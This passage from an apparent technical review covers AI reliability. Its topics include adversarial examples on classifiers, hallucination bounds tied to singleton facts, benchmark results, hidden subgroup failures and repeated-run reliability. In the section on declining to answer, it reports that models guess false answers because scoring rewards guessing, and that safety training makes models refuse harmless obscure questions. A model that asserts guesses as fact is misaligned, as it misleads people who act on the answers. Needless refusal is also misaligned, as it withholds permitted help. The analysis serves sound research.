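The accuracies in the table weaken the result considerably. ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of random images. If its mistakes were scattered at random, five images close to a correctly classified one would include at least one mistake 76% of the time, and the search can try many more than five. So the experiment shows that a mediocre classifier makes errors near images it classifies correctly. This is much less surprising than finding such errors in a network that made no mistakes in 20 million tests.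 The samples were also small, with 20 starting images in each of ten repetitions.

Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of the misclassified images and found no clear pattern. The networks' mistakes were spread over all the viewpoints, whereas people find it harder to recognise objects that are upside down or seen from an unusual angle. Developers therefore could not have avoided these mistakes by telling users to keep the camera upright.

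To study accurate classifiers, the researchers went back to simpler data, in which every input is a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. A single number is therefore enough to tell the classes apart. Neural networks classified more than 99% of random test inputs correctly, but until the training set became very large, the search found errors inside the support near almost every correctly classified input. When the lists grew from 20 numbers to 100, the networks needed nearly 100 times as many training examples to become robust. With 500 numbers, even ten million examples were too few.

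Training the network on the errors did not fix the problem here. The researchers added 20,000 of the errors they had found to 100,000 ordinary examples with 100 numbers each and trained the network again. The search still found errors every time. They had expected this, because the errors come from the training distribution, so adding them only makes the training set slightly larger. This was a weak test, though, because they added the errors only once, while adversarial training usually involves attacking the network repeatedly as it learns.

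Luck in the starting values also made a large difference. Madan and colleagues took one network that had turned out robust on lists of 20 numbers, and changed one thing at a time:

| What the researchers changed | Inputs with an error nearby |
|---|---|
| Only the random choices of the search | 14% |
| The randomness of the training process | 22% |
| The sample of training data | 8% |
| The network's random starting values | 99% |

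An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because networks of both kinds can score above 99%. Safety evidence about one trained model may therefore not apply to another trained on the same data with the same code.

### Long carries in addition

People ask AI systems to do arithmetic, and the distribution of arithmetic problems is easy to write down. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two five-digit numbers. There are ten billion such sums, and the model saw fewer than two million of them, so it could not have memorised the answers. According to a later paper by the same researchers, it reached 99% accuracy.

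The model writes its answer from left to right, which makes carrying hard. In 54,321 + 45,679, the units add up to 10 and produce a carry. The other columns each add up to 9, so the carry passes through all of them and the answer is 100,000. The model has to compute the carry from the units before it writes the first digit.

Quirke and Barez examined the model's internal workings and found that it computes a typical digit of the answer from only that digit's column and the two to its right. Those three columns are enough for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but not for 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The researchers predicted from this analysis, rather than from failures in a random sample, that the model would do badly on long carries, and tests confirmed it.

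How rare is such a sum? Out of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and ten add up to exactly 9. For a carry to run through all five columns, the units must produce a carry and the other four columns must each add up to 9. If all numbers are equally likely, the probability is

0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A test of 1,000 random sums would have a 96% chance of containing none. Carries that pass through at least two 9s are much more common, at about 1.35% of sums, which is roughly the share that a model with 99% accuracy gets wrong.

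Scarcity in the training data can't explain this failure, because Quirke and Barez deliberately added extra sums with long carries. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that making these sums more frequent sped up training but did not reduce the loss. Giving the single layer more attention heads, the components that move information between digits, did not help either. The smallest design that made a significant difference had two layers with three heads each.

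The researchers then trained 46 models, nearly all with more than one layer, and devoted 60% of the training data to known hard cases. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The accurate models that could add all learned to sort columns into three kinds: those that always produce a carry, those that never do, and those that add up to 9, where a carry depends on the columns to the right.

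Adding training examples helped fix another error. When an early model subtracted a number from itself, it answered −000000 instead of +000000. This question comes up only once in a million with random six-digit numbers, so Quirke and colleagues raised its frequency to 0.6% of the training data. Developers who find a failure on rare inputs therefore need to know whether the model lacks examples or is too small to learn the rule, since extra data will fix only the first problem. The failure with carries may not occur in large language models, which add numbers by different methods.

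### Distance from the training examples

If errors come from gaps in the training data, a model should be easier to fool on inputs that are far from any training example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this with adversarially trained networks on real-image datasets. For each test image, they measured the average distance to the five nearest training images in the network's internal representation. They then tried to fool the network by changing the test image's pixels within a fixed limit.

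The attacks succeeded more often on test images that were further from the training images. They succeeded on 6.4% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 37.9% in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), although the networks' ordinary accuracy was almost the same on both, at 86.1% and 87.0%. The CIFAR-10 test images were further from their training images on average, which fits the explanation, but images far from the training data may also be harder for other reasons.

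Zhang and colleagues then looked for "blind spots", which are images that the network still classifies correctly but that lie in regions the training data covers poorly. They created such images by slightly lowering the contrast of handwritten digits from MNIST. At 90% of the original contrast, accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 9.7% to 75.2%. The success rate was only 15.2% if the permitted change to each pixel shrank along with the contrast. With the contrast at 70% and a lighter background, attacks succeeded 99.95% of the time whether or not the permitted change was reduced, and accuracy was still 98.1%.

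The researchers treat the altered digits as part of the true distribution because people can read them easily, but this is a judgement. MNIST digits have a black background, and the process behind MNIST may never produce the grey background of the altered ones, so someone else could reasonably call this a small distribution shift. The results on unaltered test images avoid this objection for the starting images, and artificial data avoid it for the errors as well.

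### Are adversarial examples outside the distribution?

In the concentric spheres experiment, the search found adversarial examples without leaving the data distribution. This is a counterexample to the general claim that attacks work by pushing an input off the distribution, into a region where the network has learned nothing useful. Many researchers have explained adversarial examples this way, and some have designed defences based on that explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanation is right for photographs.

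Testing this on real images requires a substitute for the unknown distribution. As Madan and colleagues note, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele approximated it in 2019 with generative models, which learn to produce images that resemble their training data. But a generative model may produce images that the real process never would, so errors on its images are only approximately in-distribution. Madan and colleagues accept that their own search on ImageNet photographs has the same limitation, because another network estimated how each scene would look from a slightly different angle.

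Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the most direct evidence for the off-distribution view in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image as a cat with that confidence. Most of the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

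They then asked how many dimensions this set has. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the most it could have is 3,072. One of their measures, the participation ratio, starts from the variances λ of the images along independent directions:

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10²/10 = 10. The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for real photographs of the same class. Another measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

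So the images that the network confidently classifies as cats vary in almost every possible direction, while photographs of cats vary in very few. A set that extends in so many directions passes close to every image, including photographs of dogs and aeroplanes. On this account, a small change to a photograph can fool the network because a region it classifies as "cat" is always nearby, usually made up of images that no camera would take.

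The theory predicts that networks that are harder to fool have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. The pattern is a correlation, and training a network to resist attacks could lower the dimension without the lower dimension causing the robustness. The paper's argument that lower dimension causes robustness relies on a simplified geometric model.

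Other work suggests that adversarial examples may not need a data distribution. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that, for any given input, some small change will very probably change the answer of an untrained network with random weights. These changes are not errors in the usual sense, because an untrained network has not learned any correct answers, but the proof shows that this sensitivity can come from the network's structure alone.

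These explanations are compatible, because attacks can exploit inputs inside the distribution as well as outside it. A perfect filter for unfamiliar images would block the noise-like "cats" but let through every misclassified point that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres.

### From artificial data to natural images

The spheres experiment refutes the claim that a model with a very low error rate on its own distribution must be safe from nearby errors. It can't be used to estimate how close the errors are in a real system, because the distances depend on the shape of the data.

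Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their limit holds for MNIST and found that it doesn't. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images but is 6.59 away from an image on average. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were only 1.3 away. A network with adversarial training had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. Unlike on the spheres, developers can therefore move errors further away on MNIST without reducing the error rate.

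The main difference between the spheres and photographs is that points on a sphere are spread evenly, whereas images of one class are bunched together. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this for photographs of seeds and food and for AI-generated images. They found that each class occupies a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that this part shrinks rapidly as the resolution rises. When they put their measurements into a well-known theorem of the same type as the one for spheres, it gave a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative.

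Even so, attacks became easier at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same images at four sizes. One classifier was built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The average squared change per pixel needed to fool this classifier on 90% of images was ten times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. Real images thus show the trend that the theorems predict, even though they don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

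## Rare facts: the theorems and the measurements

Finding an error on the concentric spheres took a deliberate search, but users of a language model can run into one by asking an ordinary question, such as when a little-known person was born. The question may come from the same distribution as the training text, but if that text never stated the answer, the model cannot work it out. Statisticians can estimate how often this will happen by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

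### Why more text brings more rare facts

In a large body of text, a few items are very common and a huge number are very rare. A power law describes this pattern, with the frequency of the i-th most common item proportional to 1/i^α. A smaller α means that rare items make up more of the text. If α is 1, the thousandth most common item appears a thousandth as often as the most common one.

Adding more text gives many rare items a second and third mention, but it also brings in items that had never appeared before. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a classic result to show how slowly the balance changes. In a large sample of m items from a power law with no limit on the number of different items, the expected share of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once is

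C × m^(1/α − 1),

where C depends only on α. If α is 1.5, a thousand times as much data cuts this share to a tenth. If α is 1.1, the same increase cuts it only by about half, and getting it down to a tenth would take a hundred billion times as much data.

Cao and colleagues measured an α of about 1 for both Wikipedia articles and stories, and 1.5 for computer code, by counting words and similar units. Facts are harder to count, and the idea that they follow a similar pattern is a plausible conjecture.

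### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a collection of 20 birthday notices has eight about Einstein, five about Marie Curie, three about Darwin, and one each about four private citizens. How likely is the next notice from the same source to be about someone not already in the collection?

Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next notice is about someone new as the share of notices about people who appear only once, which here is 4/20, or 20%. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953. To see why it works, we can remove one of the 20 notices at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its subject is missing from the other 19 only if it was one of the four single notices, which has a 20% chance.

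The 20% is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that concern a fact seen exactly once. Four of the seven people appear only once, and they account for four of the 20 notices. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all facts that have not yet appeared, without identifying any of them. With 20 notices the estimate is very rough, but for any distribution its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so it is accurate with millions of examples.

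### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on how often a language model makes things up. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The result concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. With probability at least 1 − δ,

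H ≥ S − M − 3e^(−s)/δ − √( 6 ln(6/δ) / n ).

H is the share of the model's statements that are false, S is the singleton rate, M is the model's miscalibration, and n is the number of training documents. The number s is defined so that false statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to 1.

Kalai and Vempala illustrate their assumptions with posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. They assume that training documents are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that each document states at most one such fact and never a false one. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, as the lunches people did not eat outnumber those they did. The facts also have no pattern, so after training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. (A weaker version lets some unseen statements be likelier than others, up to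 a fixed factor.) The model also writes without a prompt. Several of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in reality, where training data contain mistakes and users ask unusual questions.

Suppose a model produces each of 1,000 statements once in a million documents. The model is calibrated on this group if the statements together appear 1,000 times in a million real documents. Calibration constrains only the group's average, so some of the statements may be true and fairly common while others are false and never occur.

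If half of the lunch posts in the training data describe a lunch that appears only once, about half of future posts will describe lunches that are not in the data. A calibrated model will therefore describe unseen lunches about half the time. Almost all possible reports of unseen lunches are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones, so about half of the model's lunch reports will be hallucinations.

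Base models tend to be calibrated because of how they are trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it considers likely, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss. A well-trained model should have little to gain from such a simple change.

The bound does not cover errors about facts that the training data repeat many times, because these facts contribute nothing to the singleton rate. Most published articles appear in several indexes and reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent article titles. The same should hold for well-known court cases, although lawyers have submitted invented cases to judges. The bound also excludes errors about facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger.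 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, gets the correct answer of 1, so the error came from a weak model rather than a missing fact.

### The birthday theorem

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". Each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training examples give either that answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the training data answer exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

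error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − M,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and S and M are again the singleton rate and the miscalibration.

For birthdays, E is 364. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out the correction terms, which are small only if there are a great many examples:

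| Birthday examples in the training data | Lower limit on the error rate (S = 20%, perfect calibration) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 8% |
| 100 million | 18% |
| 10 billion | 19% |

The earlier bound would be useless here because, at 99% confidence, its third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, far more than the singleton rate. The new theorem subtracts only 2/364, about half a point. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so with enough data the limit is nearly exact.

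The 20% is a share of questions asked in the same proportions as in the training data, where Einstein comes up far more often than a private citizen. The errors need not be about the people who appear once. A model could memorise all of those birthdays and still be wrong about nearly everybody who never appeared. The number of people who appear once matters because it shows how often questions will be about people who never appeared.

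The theorem assumes that training examples and test questions come from the same distribution, and the people the model gets wrong are in that distribution's support, so distribution shift doesn't explain the errors. Making the model larger or changing its design doesn't help as long as it remains calibrated.

### When hallucinations must exist, and how common they must be

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) examines whether a badly calibrated model can escape the bound. In the paper, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that are not in its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of unseen statements.

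Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones. Any unseen statement then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being true, so a model that produces even one of them is at least 99.9% likely to hallucinate some of the time. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. The only sure way to avoid hallucination in this framework is to state nothing outside the training data.

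This result shows that hallucinations exist and leaves open how common they are. For that, Das and Srivastava prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least

G × (1 − K/(δU)),

where G is the share of the model's output that is new. In the example, a model with 10% new output hallucinates at a rate of at least 9.8%, with 95% confidence.

They also identify when one version of the Kalai–Vempala bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it permits a hallucination rate of zero. This version drops the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. Its error term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound becomes vacuous once there are more than about U/K of them (1,000 in the example). The bound based on G does not depend on the amount of text, so even past that point, extra data alone cannot help a model that keeps producing new statements.

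But the replacement is weak when Das and Srivastava express it in terms of missing mass, because they must divide the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. With a missing mass of 20% and 1,000 true statements, the guaranteed hallucination rate of a calibrated model is only about 0.02%. Under the weaker assumptions, hallucinations are nearly certain to exist, but the proof allows them to be very rare.

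In this framework, a statement counts as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it, so a correct guess about something nobody would ever write down counts as a hallucination.

### Why accurate models memorise single examples

Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, on long-tailed data, a model loses accuracy if it avoids fitting isolated examples, such as a fact that appears only once in the training data. The traditional advice in machine learning was to be wary of fitting such examples because they may be flukes or mistakes.

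Feldman treats each class of inputs as a mixture of many small groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, vary by species, angle and surroundings. Suppose only one of n training photographs shows a heron in fog. If such pictures make up about 1/n of all bird photographs, learning the label from that one example will help with all the later ones. If they are a thousand times rarer, learning it will barely improve overall accuracy. A single example doesn't show which case applies, so a learner has to memorise examples from both kinds of group to do well on the first.

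In Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong after training on the same data without it. The main theorem puts a price on failing to do this:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong),

where τ depends on how the frequencies are distributed and on the size of the training set. For 50,000 kinds of item that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, so even an ideal learner makes many mistakes on this distribution.

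The theorem applies when the other examples do not reveal a singleton's label. For data such as photographs, it also assumes that learning one member of a group helps with the rest. Feldman points to models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model depends on any single example. They reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without it. The lower accuracy with privacy fits the theory, although privacy methods may also reduce accuracy in other ways. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists later studies that support Feldman's account for images and language, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests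 that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

Language models do not memorise every singleton. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a fact's average influence on training is proportional to its frequency, and later updates from more common material often overwrite what the model learned about rare facts. A trained model can therefore get singletons wrong as well as facts it never saw, although the birthday theorem's lower bound does not require errors on singletons.

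### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Nobody outside the companies that train leading models can count the singletons in their data, so researchers have tested the theory on models they trained themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records were repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' output records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

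The bound for a perfectly calibrated model would have been close to 100% at the upper end. The lower figure is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration separately, they kept the singleton rate at about 28% and repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed about the same, whereas the accuracy of a normally trained model kept improving.

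In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The experiments are good evidence that singletons and calibration affect hallucination in the predicted direction. But the strength of the effects varied a lot with the model and the data, so the experiments don't provide a formula for other models, and Miao and Kearns did not try to check the exact inequality.

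A model that can make scientific discoveries may also have to hallucinate. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that the training data do not contain. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model would have almost no chance of making a discovery, but in science, existing results make some new ideas much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true (this α is unrelated to the one in the power law). They prove that the expected number of discoveries per hallucination on this frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 20% chance of being true, the model makes an average of four false proposals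 for every discovery.

Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the models' training data ended. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. Developers who remove singletons to reduce hallucination may therefore also lose correct new ideas, at least in fields where the facts have some pattern. This trade-off doesn't apply to birthdays, which have no pattern to learn, so a guess is right only one time in 365.

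### What current models get wrong

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered a question more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to it, and Alex Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the popularity of the question's subject. Badhe and colleagues conclude from this and later work that rare facts take disproportionately more data to learn, and that larger models and datasets have mainly improved performance on common facts.

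*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that measures whether current models can supply a fact and whether they assert something false when they can't. A simple accuracy score does not separate the two. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot use search or other tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident.

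One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not get fully right, not the number of all questions or of all answers it gave. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are false.

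In October 2026, the firm released a new version of the test, without the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is next at 11%. Carbon also has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It scored 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly how each model dealt with the whole set of questions:

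| | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 supplied more facts than Carbon but gave more than four times as many false answers. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon would be safer for anyone who will act on the answers without checking them.

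Scores were much lower when Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025. Only three of 36 models gave more correct than incorrect answers, and the best net score was 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the two most accurate models then, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of its responses were wrong.

None of these figures estimates how often a model is wrong in everyday use, because the firm chose questions that were hard for leading models. The figures also don't test the birthday theorem, because the models were trained further after the base stage and nobody has counted how often each answer appears in their training data.

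### Declining to answer

The theorems apply only to models that are calibrated or that keep producing new statements, so they do not rule out other models that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe one such system, which consists of a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models and that later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

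Models often guess instead of saying "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers test them. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

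Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so a model can still improve its score by giving answers that are only 60% likely to be right.

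Recent results show that models can learn to decline more often without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no drop in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra was told to answer only when confident, but it still gave a false answer to about half of the questions it failed to get right.

A model that knows little can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining many questions. On the earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' original ranking. Badhe and colleagues report that training for safety and helpfulness can make models refuse obscure but harmless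 questions.

Whether declining to answer counts as a success depends on the safety guarantee. If the toy dosing model replied "I don't know" to its tenth question, it would satisfy a guarantee that it never recommends a fatal dose but violate a guarantee that every patient gets a correct dose. The patient would need another source of advice.

### Looking facts up

A model that can search a database or the web does not need to have memorised a fact, so how often the fact appeared in its training data matters little. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built only from the training data can help, because models have limited capacity and can forget training data. Once the model has the relevant document, there is no statistical reason for it to contradict that document, since software can compare the answer with the source and reject mismatches.

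Kalai and colleagues cite four studies in which search or retrieval reduced hallucination. In the clinical study of 34 models mentioned earlier, clean evidence removed more than three quarters of the high-risk errors. That is close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the evidence, whereas in ordinary use the model has to find it. Jackson and colleagues argue that finding it already takes some knowledge, such as what an acronym in the user's question stands for.

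Models can also fail when they have the right information. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms and signs. Search will often find nothing for the rarest facts, such as a private citizen's birthday that no public document records. In those cases, a scoring system that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for guessing.

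## Retesting models that had already passed: subgroups, repetition and rewording

Models fail on ordinary tasks that their test scores suggest they have mastered, as well as on questions whose answers were never in their training data, such as a private citizen's birthday. Researchers have found many of the failures on ordinary tasks by retesting the same models. They compare groups of inputs within a test, run each task many times, or reword questions without changing the answers.

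### Subgroups hidden by a broad label

A lung cancer detection model may learn from scans labelled only "cancer" or "no cancer". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan, and tumours in different parts of the lung. A test that uses only the broad label gives one score for all of them.

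In an invented example, 90% of the tumours in a test are solid and the model finds 98% of these, but it finds only 68% of the subsolid ones. Its overall detection rate is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

A hospital that sees only the 95% figure won't know that the model misses about one in three subsolid tumours. Like marginal coverage, the figure is a true average, but the hospital can infer little from it about a particular patient.

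This problem is called hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were the first to define the term, according to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). They measured the problem in three ways. Schema completion means adding the missing, finer labels and scoring the model on each. Error auditing means looking for patterns in the model's mistakes. Algorithmic measurement means using software to group similar images without labels, then comparing the groups' error rates. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

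### Finding failing subgroups automatically

Software can search for failing subgroups that nobody has thought to label. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional definition of what such software looks for. A subgroup S is an "error slice" if

(average error in S) − (average error overall) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the testers choose. In the lung example, the error rate is 32% for subsolid tumours and 5% overall, so the difference is 27 percentage points.

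A fixed error-rate threshold works badly for small groups. If a model's true error rate on a group of 20 patients is 5%, there is a 7.5% chance that it gets three or more of them wrong, which gives a measured error rate of at least 15%. *GH-ESD* therefore checks whether errors become steadily more common as images fit a description more closely. For example, a detector might miss more pedestrians as the street gets darker.

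*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a method that finds failing subgroups and explains them using concepts people understand. The researchers tested it on data in which they already knew some of the failing subgroups, and most of the groups it found consisted mainly of images from a single known subgroup. The method can also split a known subgroup further. For instance, among photographs of men with blond hair, young men and men with rosy cheeks may be separate problems. The test doesn't show how many unknown subgroups the method misses, and on its main measure, a small group drawn entirely from a failing subgroup scores as well as the whole subgroup.

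Searching through many subgroups also produces false alarms. If software tests 1,000 groups that are all normal, and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, it will flag about 50. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) accepts automatic searches as a source of candidates, provided testers later check separately whether the candidates are real. In practice, this means checking them on new data.

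*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why some subgroups are hard to find by any of the usual methods. Comparing patients by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, misses failures that depend on image features that nobody recorded. Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that look unlike the training data, catch extreme outliers but can miss slight differences in how a hospital takes its X-rays. Clustering methods group images by the network's internal representation, but training tends to make the network discard variation that seems irrelevant to the label, so the representation may have lost the feature that would explain the failure.

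Finding the subgroup matters because many remedies start from a list of groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for improving a model's performance on its worst group typically assume that developers can identify the groups at least approximately. Testers also need to know a group before they can deliberately test more of its members.

### Succeeding every time

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Most benchmarks run each task only once. An AI agent that scores 90% on such a benchmark might solve the same 90% of tasks every time and always fail the rest, or it might solve every task nine times out of ten. Users can learn which tasks to avoid only in the first case, because in the second any task might fail.

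A measure called pass^k distinguishes the two agents. It is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the agent has probability p of succeeding on a task in each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of them with probability pᵏ. For the second agent and ten runs, this is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

| Runs of each task | First agent succeeds every time | Second agent succeeds every time |
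|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with an average success rate of 90% will succeed in all ten runs on between 35% and 90% of tasks, so the average alone is not enough to calculate this figure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that, for a system made of several agents, multiplying the agents' success rates gives the wrong answer if they tend to fail together, as agents built on the same model often do.

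Real models can be much closer to the first agent than to the second. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 541 prompts, and it answered 92.1% correctly in a single run. If every prompt had the same chance of success, the model would have passed all ten of ten runs on only 44% of the prompts. It passed all ten on 85.6%, even though the researchers used a more random setting for the repeated runs. Most of its failures were therefore concentrated on certain prompts.

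Agents score lower on longer tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine business tasks in real software. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of the tasks. By the same reasoning as before, its average success rate in a single run could be between 52% and 88%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

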